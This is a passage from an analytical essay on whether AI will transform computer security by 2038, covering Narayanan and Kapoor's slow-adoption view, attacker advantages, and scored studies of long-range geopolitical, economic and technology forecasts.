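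In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, whose title states that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. *TasteVal*, published two months later, is evidence against this, at least for choosing experiments. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and named the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things that need better evidence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now treat self-improvement as an open question. This makes their position easier to reconcile with the evidence from inside AI companies and less certain than it was in 2025.

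### Attackers don't have to wait

These limits on the speed of adoption don't slow criminals, who need no purchasing committee, staff training or regulator's approval. Criminals can also use tools that are too unreliable for defenders to adopt. Narayanan's keynote included measurements of models from three leading companies over about two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing in recoverable ways, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A hospital can't trust its records to an agent that fails unpredictably three times in ten, but an extortionist can use one that fails 95 times in a hundred by aiming it at 1,000 hospitals and collecting from 50.

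In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that AI would change the job market slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agreed that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They wrote that whether misuse gets out of hand depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

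This answer considerably weakens the case for slow change in security. If attackers can skip adoption, the slow electrification of factories still suggests that the economy will transform slowly, but it gives no reason to expect today's security measures to hold, so the case depends on defenders adapting.

Kapoor and Narayanan give two precedents for that. Fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs until something goes wrong, have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders got more out of them, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard tool of defence. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers.

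The worms of the early internet, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine, caused more trouble. For a brief period they completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and fixing software faster. This is close to what Pieters described: a new kind of attack made existing controls obsolete, and defenders found a new balance, while most of life went on as before. The episode is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that security changes through local thresholds.

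Both precedents are most reassuring for organisations that can repair their own software. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and at real risk. Several of these are also the cautious adopters whose slowness their 2025 essay explained. This weakens the argument from slow adoption, because the longer a hospital takes to adopt new defences, the longer attackers have to exploit the old ones. Keeping the best models away from criminals doesn't solve this. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones, and a hospital that takes three years to change its software can't do much in a few months.

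They propose spending public money on defence, for example by using AI to test the systems of schools and power companies before criminals do. They don't expect this to happen automatically, and they have little confidence that the US federal government can organise it. So they are predicting that large technology companies will adapt their defences, but only recommending that almost everyone else do so.

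### Software spreads faster than wiring

Electrifying a factory took copper, new machines and often a new building, while an AI agent takes a few minutes to set up. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion answers this well for productivity, since opening an account is easy and many of those 10 million people may hardly use it. The answer is much weaker for security, because an agent that can read its owner's email and spend their money is worth attacking from the day the owner connects it, however rarely they use it. In Danaher's terms, the number of connections is what matters, and agents can add millions of them in weeks.

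Narayanan and Kapoor have noticed part of the problem. They once attributed the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami to a cognitive bias, but later decided they had been wrong. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years of practice first, at work or at a friend's house, while prices fell and connections slowly improved. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people no longer get that practice. They still think that habits change slowly, but a population that has powerful new tools and hasn't yet learned to use them safely is close to ideal for a fraudster.

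Other critics doubt that a slow start is any guide to what comes later. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can. If it does, it could also take over the testing, retraining and reorganising that slowed the adoption of past technologies.

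Narayanan replies that many of the limits lie outside the machine. A new medicine can need clinical trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the results. Some security work has similar limits, since a power company has to send people to replace old equipment and a treaty needs governments willing to sign. Much of computer security doesn't, because software can be tested on copies and installed remotely. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for weapons and power stations, but not very convincing for code.

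### What the view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to sketch the world of 2035 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. But their premises and Pieters's imply testable predictions. One or two of the ten controls listed at the start should be gone by the end of 2038, at different times and for different reasons, and working replacements should follow within a few years. Security would have changed completely in one or two fields and remained recognisable in the others.

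A 15 per cent chance spread evenly over the twelve years from the end of 2026 is about 1.3 per cent a year for each control. At that rate, the chance that all ten are still in use at the end of 2030 is 58 per cent, and the chance that three or more have gone is about one in 75. The 15 per cent is only an illustration, so three unrelated failures might mean that the figure was too low, but three failures with the same cause would be evidence that the thresholds are linked.

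Faster AI progress wouldn't count against this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their slower scenarios once AI can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks, but that milestone wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. A fair test of their view has to look at controls, institutions and victims.

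| What the view expects | What would count against it by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Controls fail separately, often years apart | Three of the ten fail within about a year of one another, from the same cause |
| Defenders recover within a few years of a surge in attacks | Large banks and cloud companies lose more to intruders every year from 2027 to 2030, despite having the best AI tools |
| Cautious institutions keep people in charge of dangerous decisions | Several large countries let AI run power grids or air traffic with nobody supervising it |
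| AI is not meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | In controlled trials, AI talks people out of their money far more often than trained people can |

The last expectation is Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction from 2025. It matters for security because fraud consists largely of persuading people to act against their own interests. The third expectation is the safest of the four. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

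The second is the most important to watch, because the argument depends heavily on defenders adapting. Both sides expect hospitals to have a bad few years, so that would settle little. A similar period for the large cloud companies would be much harder to reconcile with the argument, because they have skilled staff and early access to the best models.

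## The case that such dates cannot be forecast

People who expect a sharp change and people who expect several small ones both put odds on a transformation by 2038. A third group thinks nobody can honestly give such odds. These sceptics may still expect great changes, but they refuse to say when.

Part of their argument is that small errors grow. Weather simulations that start from slightly wrong measurements are badly wrong within weeks, and a forecast of security in 2038 has to account for twelve years of research, budgets, elections and wars. If a change requires ten steps, and a forecaster gives each a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 35 per cent. If the true figure for each step is 80 per cent, the chance of all ten is only 11 per cent, so a small overestimate at each step more than triples the final forecast. *The promises and pitfalls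 of long term forecasting*, a forum post on the early results of a tournament, concludes that such long-range forecasts resemble opinion polls. Predicted dates are just as sensitive to small errors. In the curves of self-accelerating growth, a barely measurable difference moved the predicted date of the singularity by almost ten years.

Forecasting discoveries is a separate problem. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. A forecaster can expect mathematicians to find a faster way to break some encryption scheme one day, but the date depends on how hard that method is to find, which nobody knows until someone finds it.

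A careful physicist could have put a rough date on the atomic bomb six or seven years ahead, but hardly earlier, even though people had imagined the bomb long before. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima. But Szilard didn't know which element would sustain one, and chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until the end of 1938.

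Forecasters face few consequences for being wrong. Someone who predicts a transformation in twenty years gets attention now and may have retired by the time the prediction proves wrong. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score, as Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in 2019, writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Philip Tetlock's best-known study, which sceptics like to cite, found that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened and that specialists struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields. It supports the sceptics less than they suppose, because most of its forecasts reached only one to five years ahead and so couldn't show whether forecasting 25 years ahead is futile.

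*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps on this question. Radical Skeptics believe that tiny events nobody can measure change the course of history, and that nobody can tell whether it will return to its earlier course. In their view, forecasters who seem to see far ahead have been lucky.

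Moderate Meliorists accept that surprises will sometimes prove even the best forecasters wrong, but they expect some political changes to be predictable in the way that landslides are. An engineer can say how quickly the risk of a house sliding down a hill rises with the slope, the soil and the storms, but not on which night it will happen.

Each camp can explain away nearly any result. Skeptics can call a success a fluke, and Meliorists can complain that a failed test used the wrong experts. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want both to bet beforehand on how much expertise will help. In their example, Skeptics bet on an advantage of zero on a standard scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Meliorists bet on 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An observed advantage of 0.4 would then be four standard deviations from the Skeptics' prediction but about 1.3 from the Meliorists'.

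### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if the country backed it with a verifiable test explosion. He asked 34 people the same question in 1997. He gave each group 21 candidates, including terrorist groups as a single entry. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation.

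Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 34 specialized in borders. Tetlock compared each set of specialists with the other participants, who were highly educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues had forecasters estimate the chance that a change would happen by a certain year, without having to name the exact year. A sensible question about 2038 takes the same form. They chose subjects that change slowly and for partly known reasons, because they wanted to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

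They scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Predicting that nothing will happen easily gets a low score on rare events, so the team compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One predicted no change anywhere, and the other assigned every case a probability equal to the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

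| Subject and horizon | Cases that changed | Score for "no change" | Score for the true frequency | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
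| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists easily beat both rules at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9 per cent to the others, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, the specialists had no advantage over the generalists. They gave an average of 37 per cent to the changes that happened within 25 years, the generalists gave 41 per cent, and both gave 14 per cent to the changes that didn't happen. Both groups still beat the simple rules, though only narrowly at 25 years.

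When nuclear specialists gave an event more than a 50 per cent chance, it failed to happen 23 per cent of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45 per cent for generalists (37 of 83). For forecasts about borders, the figures were 24 and 27 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues call these false positive rates, although statisticians usually use that term for the share of non-events that a forecaster wrongly predicted would happen. By that measure, every group's rate was about 2 per cent.

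The groups differed much more in how many real changes they caught. By the team's counts, which leave out forecasts of exactly 50 per cent, nuclear specialists had given a probability above 50 per cent to 74 per cent of the changes that happened, and generalists to only 41 per cent. On borders, specialists caught 37 per cent of changes and generalists 34 per cent. So the nuclear specialists weren't just raising false alarms, which Tetlock and colleagues had half expected of people whose careers depend on the danger.

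### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

To build a nuclear bomb, a country has to enrich uranium or make plutonium, and scientists understand these steps well. Political scientists know much less about why borders change. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss key insights. By contrast, someone who reads the newspapers closely may know nearly as much about a border dispute as a specialist does.

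One specialist wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The specialist made exceptions for India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and for North Korea, which was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested the next year, and North Korea tested in 2006, nine years after the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might reproduce most such forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or economic help could make it stop.

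A Skeptic can reply that the questions were easy, since anyone could rule out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues checked this by treating only the three countries that did declare as the hard cases, then adding Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists stayed ahead each time. But the team conceded part of the point in a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. In 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists had a 97 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen change above a randomly chosen non-change, and generalists had an 89 per cent chance. The team took such high scores to mean that most of the questions were fairly easy, that the forecasters were unusually gifted, or, most probably, some of both.

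The result suggests that a forecast about 2038 deserves more trust when the change needs a series of difficult engineering steps that outsiders can watch, such as those needed to build a machine that breaks today's encryption. A government's decision to attack a rival before the gap in AI widens looks more like a border dispute, so a forecast of it deserves less trust.

### How much the 25-year test can bear

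Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule, and say they were surprised to have anything worth writing up. Forecasters judged about one country a minute. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 per cent had to round it to zero, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The questions also came from one fairly calm period, and a different period might have favoured different forecasters.

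A forecast of change "within 25 years" is also correct if the change comes the next year. Five of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change, involving only three countries, and only one of the five changes came more than ten years after the forecast. Counting from 1988, India and Pakistan tested after ten years and North Korea after eighteen; counting from 1997, Pakistan tested after one year and North Korea after nine. The specialists deserve credit for ruling out so many countries for 25 years, but the study offers almost no evidence on whether they can foresee a change fifteen or twenty years away. Its main statistical comparison also counts 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, although the same few decisions settled many of them.

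The scores also depend on whether a catastrophe happened during the forecast period. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while generalists put it at 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists (0.85 against 0.73), and a single outcome can't show which group had the better estimate. Forecasters who give low odds to a catastrophe look skilled until it happens. The same will be true of people who now give low odds to a transformation of security, and they won't be proved right if no transformation happens by 2038.

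The study does show one mistake that forecasters can correct without waiting for the future. Most people who started at 10 per cent or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods. A constant risk of 10 per cent over five years compounds to 41 per cent over 25. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the chance in one period and *n* is the number of periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Averaging the forecasts also helped, especially at 25 years, probably because much of the disagreement at that distance was random and cancelled out.

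### Economic forecasts with honest ranges

Economists have far more data for testing long horizons. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) used 136 data series, each covering roughly 150 years. The series covered ten variables, including growth, inflation, interest rates and population, in up to 18 countries. They fitted simple models to the first 48 years of a series, used each model to produce a range for the average of the next 10 or 25 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. The ranges were supposed to contain the true average 68 per cent of the time.

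For variables that tend to return to a normal level, such as growth, one of the best models assumes only that each year partly resembles the last. Its forecast ranges typically contained the actual value 70 per cent of the time at 10 years and 66 per cent at 25. For variables that wander, such as interest rates, the best model starts from today's value and widens its range over time. Its ranges typically contained the actual value 70 per cent of the time at 10 years and 72 per cent at 25, but the 25-year results varied widely between series, with the middle half running from 39 to 84 per cent. In their 2024 version, Lunsford and West also tested 50-year forecasts and found no well-calibrated model.

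The record of these 25-year forecasts counts against the broadest kind of scepticism. The first forecasts covered 1919 to 1943, including the Depression and much of the Second World War, and later ones covered the oil shocks and the 2008 financial crisis. No model predicted any of these events. The better models still gave reasonable ranges, because earlier decades had also been turbulent and the ranges were wide enough to allow for that.

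The choice of model matters a great deal, however. A model that treats each year as an independent draw around the historical average gave ranges that were too narrow. At 25 years, they contained the actual value only 42 per cent of the time for variables like growth. The model that suits interest rates gave ranges for those same variables that contained the actual value 98 per cent of the time, but they were about 14 times as wide, too wide to be useful. Lunsford and West could compare models across a century of results, but someone forecasting a new kind of attack has no such record to help them choose. Even that century gave each country at most four 25-year periods that didn't overlap.

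An average also hides sudden collapses, which matter most for 2038. A country can have a terrible crash in the middle of a 25-year period and still have ordinary average growth, so a forecast of that average will count as a success. Similarly, if a bank's defences hold for eleven years and collapse in the twelfth, a good average over the period does not reduce the damage.

### Officials who are too sure

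Good models can produce wide ranges, but people who work in security mostly don't give them. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgements, mostly about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

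Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. About 96 per cent of them would have improved their scores by moving every answer closer to 50 per cent.

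They were even more overconfident about the future than about facts, although Friedman warns that the forecasting questions may have been harder. *What Do We Really Know* (2025), an essay in the same journal, says that analysts should be humble because the future is unknowable.

Friedman suspects that a lack of feedback is part of the cause. Most officials never learn how good their estimates are, and Tetlock has found that experts take full credit for judgements that turn out well and explain away the rest. Friedman found support for this by showing some officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, which is a real improvement but still worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

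In another experiment, Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent, because people find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Someone asked "Will AI have made passwords useless by 2038?" is therefore likely to give too high a probability. It would be better to ask half the forecasters the opposite question, or to ask everyone to divide 100 per cent among several outcomes.

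These were quick answers to a survey, and professional analysts who take their time can do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were, if anything, too cautious. Tetlock's proliferation specialists also did well, despite working quickly, but they had studied their subject for years, an advantage that officials answering questions on every part of world affairs did not have. A senior title is therefore weak evidence that someone's odds for 2038 are good, and a scored record on similar questions would be much stronger.

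### Planning without a date

Many people conclude from this that planners should stop waiting for a date. In their RAND study of April 2026, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. For them, an event warrants preparation if it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would catch them unprepared. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AI in the same way, and to agree in advance on the observable events, or triggers, that would make them reconsider.

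Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would trigger security measures when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, without waiting for its widespread use. Governments can wait for measured effects on jobs before helping displaced workers, but they have to set up the programs years earlier. Some investments, such as hiring experts who can test AI systems, don't need a trigger because they make sense whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

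A trigger may come too late, however. Suppose hospitals need three years to replace a control, and the capability that defeats it doubles every year. They have to start when the capability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, there are nine doublings in three years, and they have to start at 1/512 of that level, when it will look trivial. A trigger set that low will also go off for many capabilities that never become dangerous, and after a few false alarms people will ignore it.

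Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. If AGI comes in the late 2020s, they write, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is clear, and many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. They also doubt that triggers should set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use a trigger to start a review, which is easier to agree on but adds another delay.

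Preparing early for everything doesn't solve the problem either. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can justify almost any precaution by citing a possible catastrophe, and money spent on a remote danger isn't available for a present one.

Planners therefore need rough odds, but not a date. Suppose a hospital can replace a control for £1 million and would lose £10 million if the control failed before it was replaced. The hospital should pay for the replacement if the chance of failure is above 10 per cent. A manager who refuses to estimate the chance and keeps the old control is acting as if it were below 10 per cent. The manager doesn't need to know whether the failure would come in 2031 or 2037, or whether the chance is 20 or 40 per cent, because the decision would be the same.

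## How accurate technology forecasts have been at twenty to thirty years

The results of earlier forecasts over the same time span can give a planner rough odds for 2038. Tetlock's 25-year questions were about what governments would do, but most claims about the future of security start with an invention. Several researchers have scored old forecasts of inventions. Their results range from 14 to 76 per cent correct, and much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted as correct.

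In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists review the list. The panel judged that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. About 80 per cent had in computing and communications, but no more than 50 per cent had in any of the other eight fields, which included defence.

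*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges marked each of the hundred forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 did. The four best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The four worst were two kinds of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence.

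Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favour, a probability of 83 per cent. They must therefore have thought each of the 100 on their first list more likely than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected 90 to 95 of those 100 to come true, about twice as many as did.

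### Forecasts with a date attached

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. They took about 300 forecasts that gave a year for a technical event, and counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon before or after that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

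*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that in the study by Fye and colleagues, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The 14 per cent covers only horizons of 11 to 20 years, because Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, yet people often quote it as evidence against forecasting twenty or thirty years ahead.

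In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, repeated the exercise for longer horizons with a plan registered in advance. Mullins took 761 checkable forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could determine the outcomes of 435, and dropped 12 of those with extreme errors before the main analysis. The last column below comes from Mullins's count of the forecast events that had happened by the time of the study, however early or late.

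| Method behind the forecast | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numbers | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Describing trends in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |
| All, with two small groups | 423 | 36% | 56% |

Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time, about as often as the rest, and economic forecasts did worst, at 19 per cent. Fye and colleagues had found that accuracy declined at longer horizons, but here the success rate was 34 per cent at 10 years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 and 37 per cent beyond 20. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, from 3 years either way at 10 years to 9 at 30, so an equal success rate means that long forecasts missed by more years, in proportion to their length.

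A random guess would have been right 21 per cent of the time. Trends, models and scenarios were far enough above that to count as better than guessing, but expert opinion was below it. Mullins concluded that every method beat guessing, which the statistical test doesn't support for expert opinion. The test checked whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and a method that isn't clearly worse may still be no better.

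Experts did poorly in Mullins's sample, but nearly all their forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964. They were the worst at predicting both whether something would happen and when. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were the best at predicting whether, and that numerical methods were the best at predicting when. Together the two studies provide little evidence about experts in general, and rather more that it helps to have a trend to extend.

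### Eighty-one forecasts of war in 2020

Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied forecasts from the 1990s that described the weapons of 2020. They took 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army project, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and Ralph Peters's 1991 novel *The War in 2020*. O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 of the statements, more than any other source.

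Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, anybody in any technologically developed country had built a complete system that passed its tests, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. The first condition corresponds to level 8 on the American military's nine-level scale of technical readiness. Kott and Perconti did not require level 9, success in real operations, because that depends on whether a war happens. Judges could give partial scores between 0 and 1.

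The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies did better. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command scored 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Statements about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50, but four of the nine contradict one another. For instance, O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while Peters and the magazine article predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down aircraft. Contradictory statements cannot both be right, which partly explains the low average.

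### One forecast under both rules

Suppose a colonel predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scout vehicles by 2020. Fye's rule allows an error of 30 per cent of the 25-year horizon, or seven and a half years, so the forecast is correct only if the vehicles arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it is correct only if someone has a working vehicle by the end of 2020.

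| What happens | Within 30% of the horizon | Working anywhere by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An army sends out robot scouts in 2006 | Wrong, too early | Right |
| An army sends them out in 2016 | Right | Right |
| An army sends them out in 2024 | Right | Wrong |
| A robot scout passes its tests in 2019, but no army buys one until 2031 | Wrong, too late | Right |

The real list contained a very similar statement, and seven of the nine experts who judged it gave it full marks. The other two gave it 0.7 and 0.3.

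Of the forecasts in Mullins's figures, 36 per cent came true near the predicted date and 56 per cent came true at all, so ignoring the date closes about half of the gap between 36 per cent and Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent. Kott and Perconti's rule was also easier to meet, because one working system in one country was enough. Partial credit explains little of the gap, since 59 of their 81 statements (73 per cent) scored above one half.

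Which rule is better depends on the decision. An army that wants to know what it might face in 2020 should use Kott and Perconti's, because an enemy's robot scout is still a problem if it arrives early. A hospital deciding when to replace its locks or encryption needs the date, because replacing them too soon wastes money and waiting too long leaves it vulnerable, so it should expect accuracy closer to Mullins's figure.

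### What the scores leave out

In the 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much useful from these studies, partly because so many of the old forecasts were vague. In 1964, for example, experts predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast must be right to count as reliable. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might mean machines that can only pass IQ tests. Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest statements, which probably raised their average accuracy, since an author with only a vague idea of a weapon is more likely to be wrong about it.

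They also deleted the caveats before scoring, so a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in another field became a forecast that it would be. They cut all of O'Hanlon's long discussion of the uncertainties. The 0.76 therefore doesn't measure calibration. The authors were too cautious if they privately gave their forecasts a 60 per cent chance on average, and much too bold if they gave them 95 per cent.

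The score also doesn't measure how hard the forecasts were. The blogger Dan Luu scored several well-known futurists and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly because Caplan made very conservative predictions. Some old forecasts described technology that already existed. The experts of 1964 predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Kott and Perconti's list includes laser-guided ammunition for tanks, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles through their guns in the 1980s.

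A proper test compares forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. Fye and Mullins used random guesses instead, which did not convince Muehlhauser. In a small study that Kott and Perconti cite, a group in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13. The natural comparison here is tossing a coin, which would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill.

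Mullins scored every forecast as a prediction of a date, which can produce odd results. A 1972 forecast said that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The forecast counts as right because it was about five years late, and the allowed margin was 30 per cent of 28 years, or just over eight years. But the forecaster expected a rise of about 50 parts per million and the actual rise was about 40, which many people would call a miss. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from the study, even though Open Philanthropy had paid for it.

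Nobody counted the technologies that arrived without a forecast, which is the worst gap for a question about surprise. Suppose forty new weapons changed how armies fought between 1995 and 2020, and forecasters had named only ten of them, along with three others that never appeared. Their forecasts would be 77 per cent right, but they would have missed three quarters of the new weapons. Kott and Perconti say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes, but they leave the counting to later work.

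Kott and Perconti repeated their main finding for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), giving the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition. In their 2018 article, the figure rises to 81 per cent if every statement that scored at least one half is counted, and to 89 per cent if every statement that pointed to a promising line of research is counted. The last definition is hard to fail, because a weapon that never works can remain promising for decades. In *Betting on blue* (2026), later published by the same college, Connable considers the evidence behind NATO's forecasts of land warfare inadequate. This is compatible with Kott and Perconti's finding, because they scored whether equipment existed, while Connable is concerned with how wars are fought.

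### The attacks that the scenarios missed

One group that did look for its own omissions, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation CNA, wrote four scenarios in 2018 for computer security in 2025. In the first, quantum computers spread to criminals despite attempts to control them. In the second, people adopt several identities because precise data exists about everybody's life. In the third, the internet splits between governments and large companies. In the fourth, security is handed over to an AI network that finds and repairs flaws by itself.

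In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, Merrill and Weber (2025) reviewed their earlier scenarios. They conclude that they were right to expect technology to advance in jumps, as it did with generative AI after 2022, and governments to treat chips and AI as national assets. They admit that they underestimated how far fake video and audio would undermine trust.

Their biggest miss was ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Criminals had begun renting it to other criminals, so an attacker no longer needed technical skill. The group had been watching the technology and missed this change in how the business worked. Merrill and Weber call this "an ironic and unacceptable miss".

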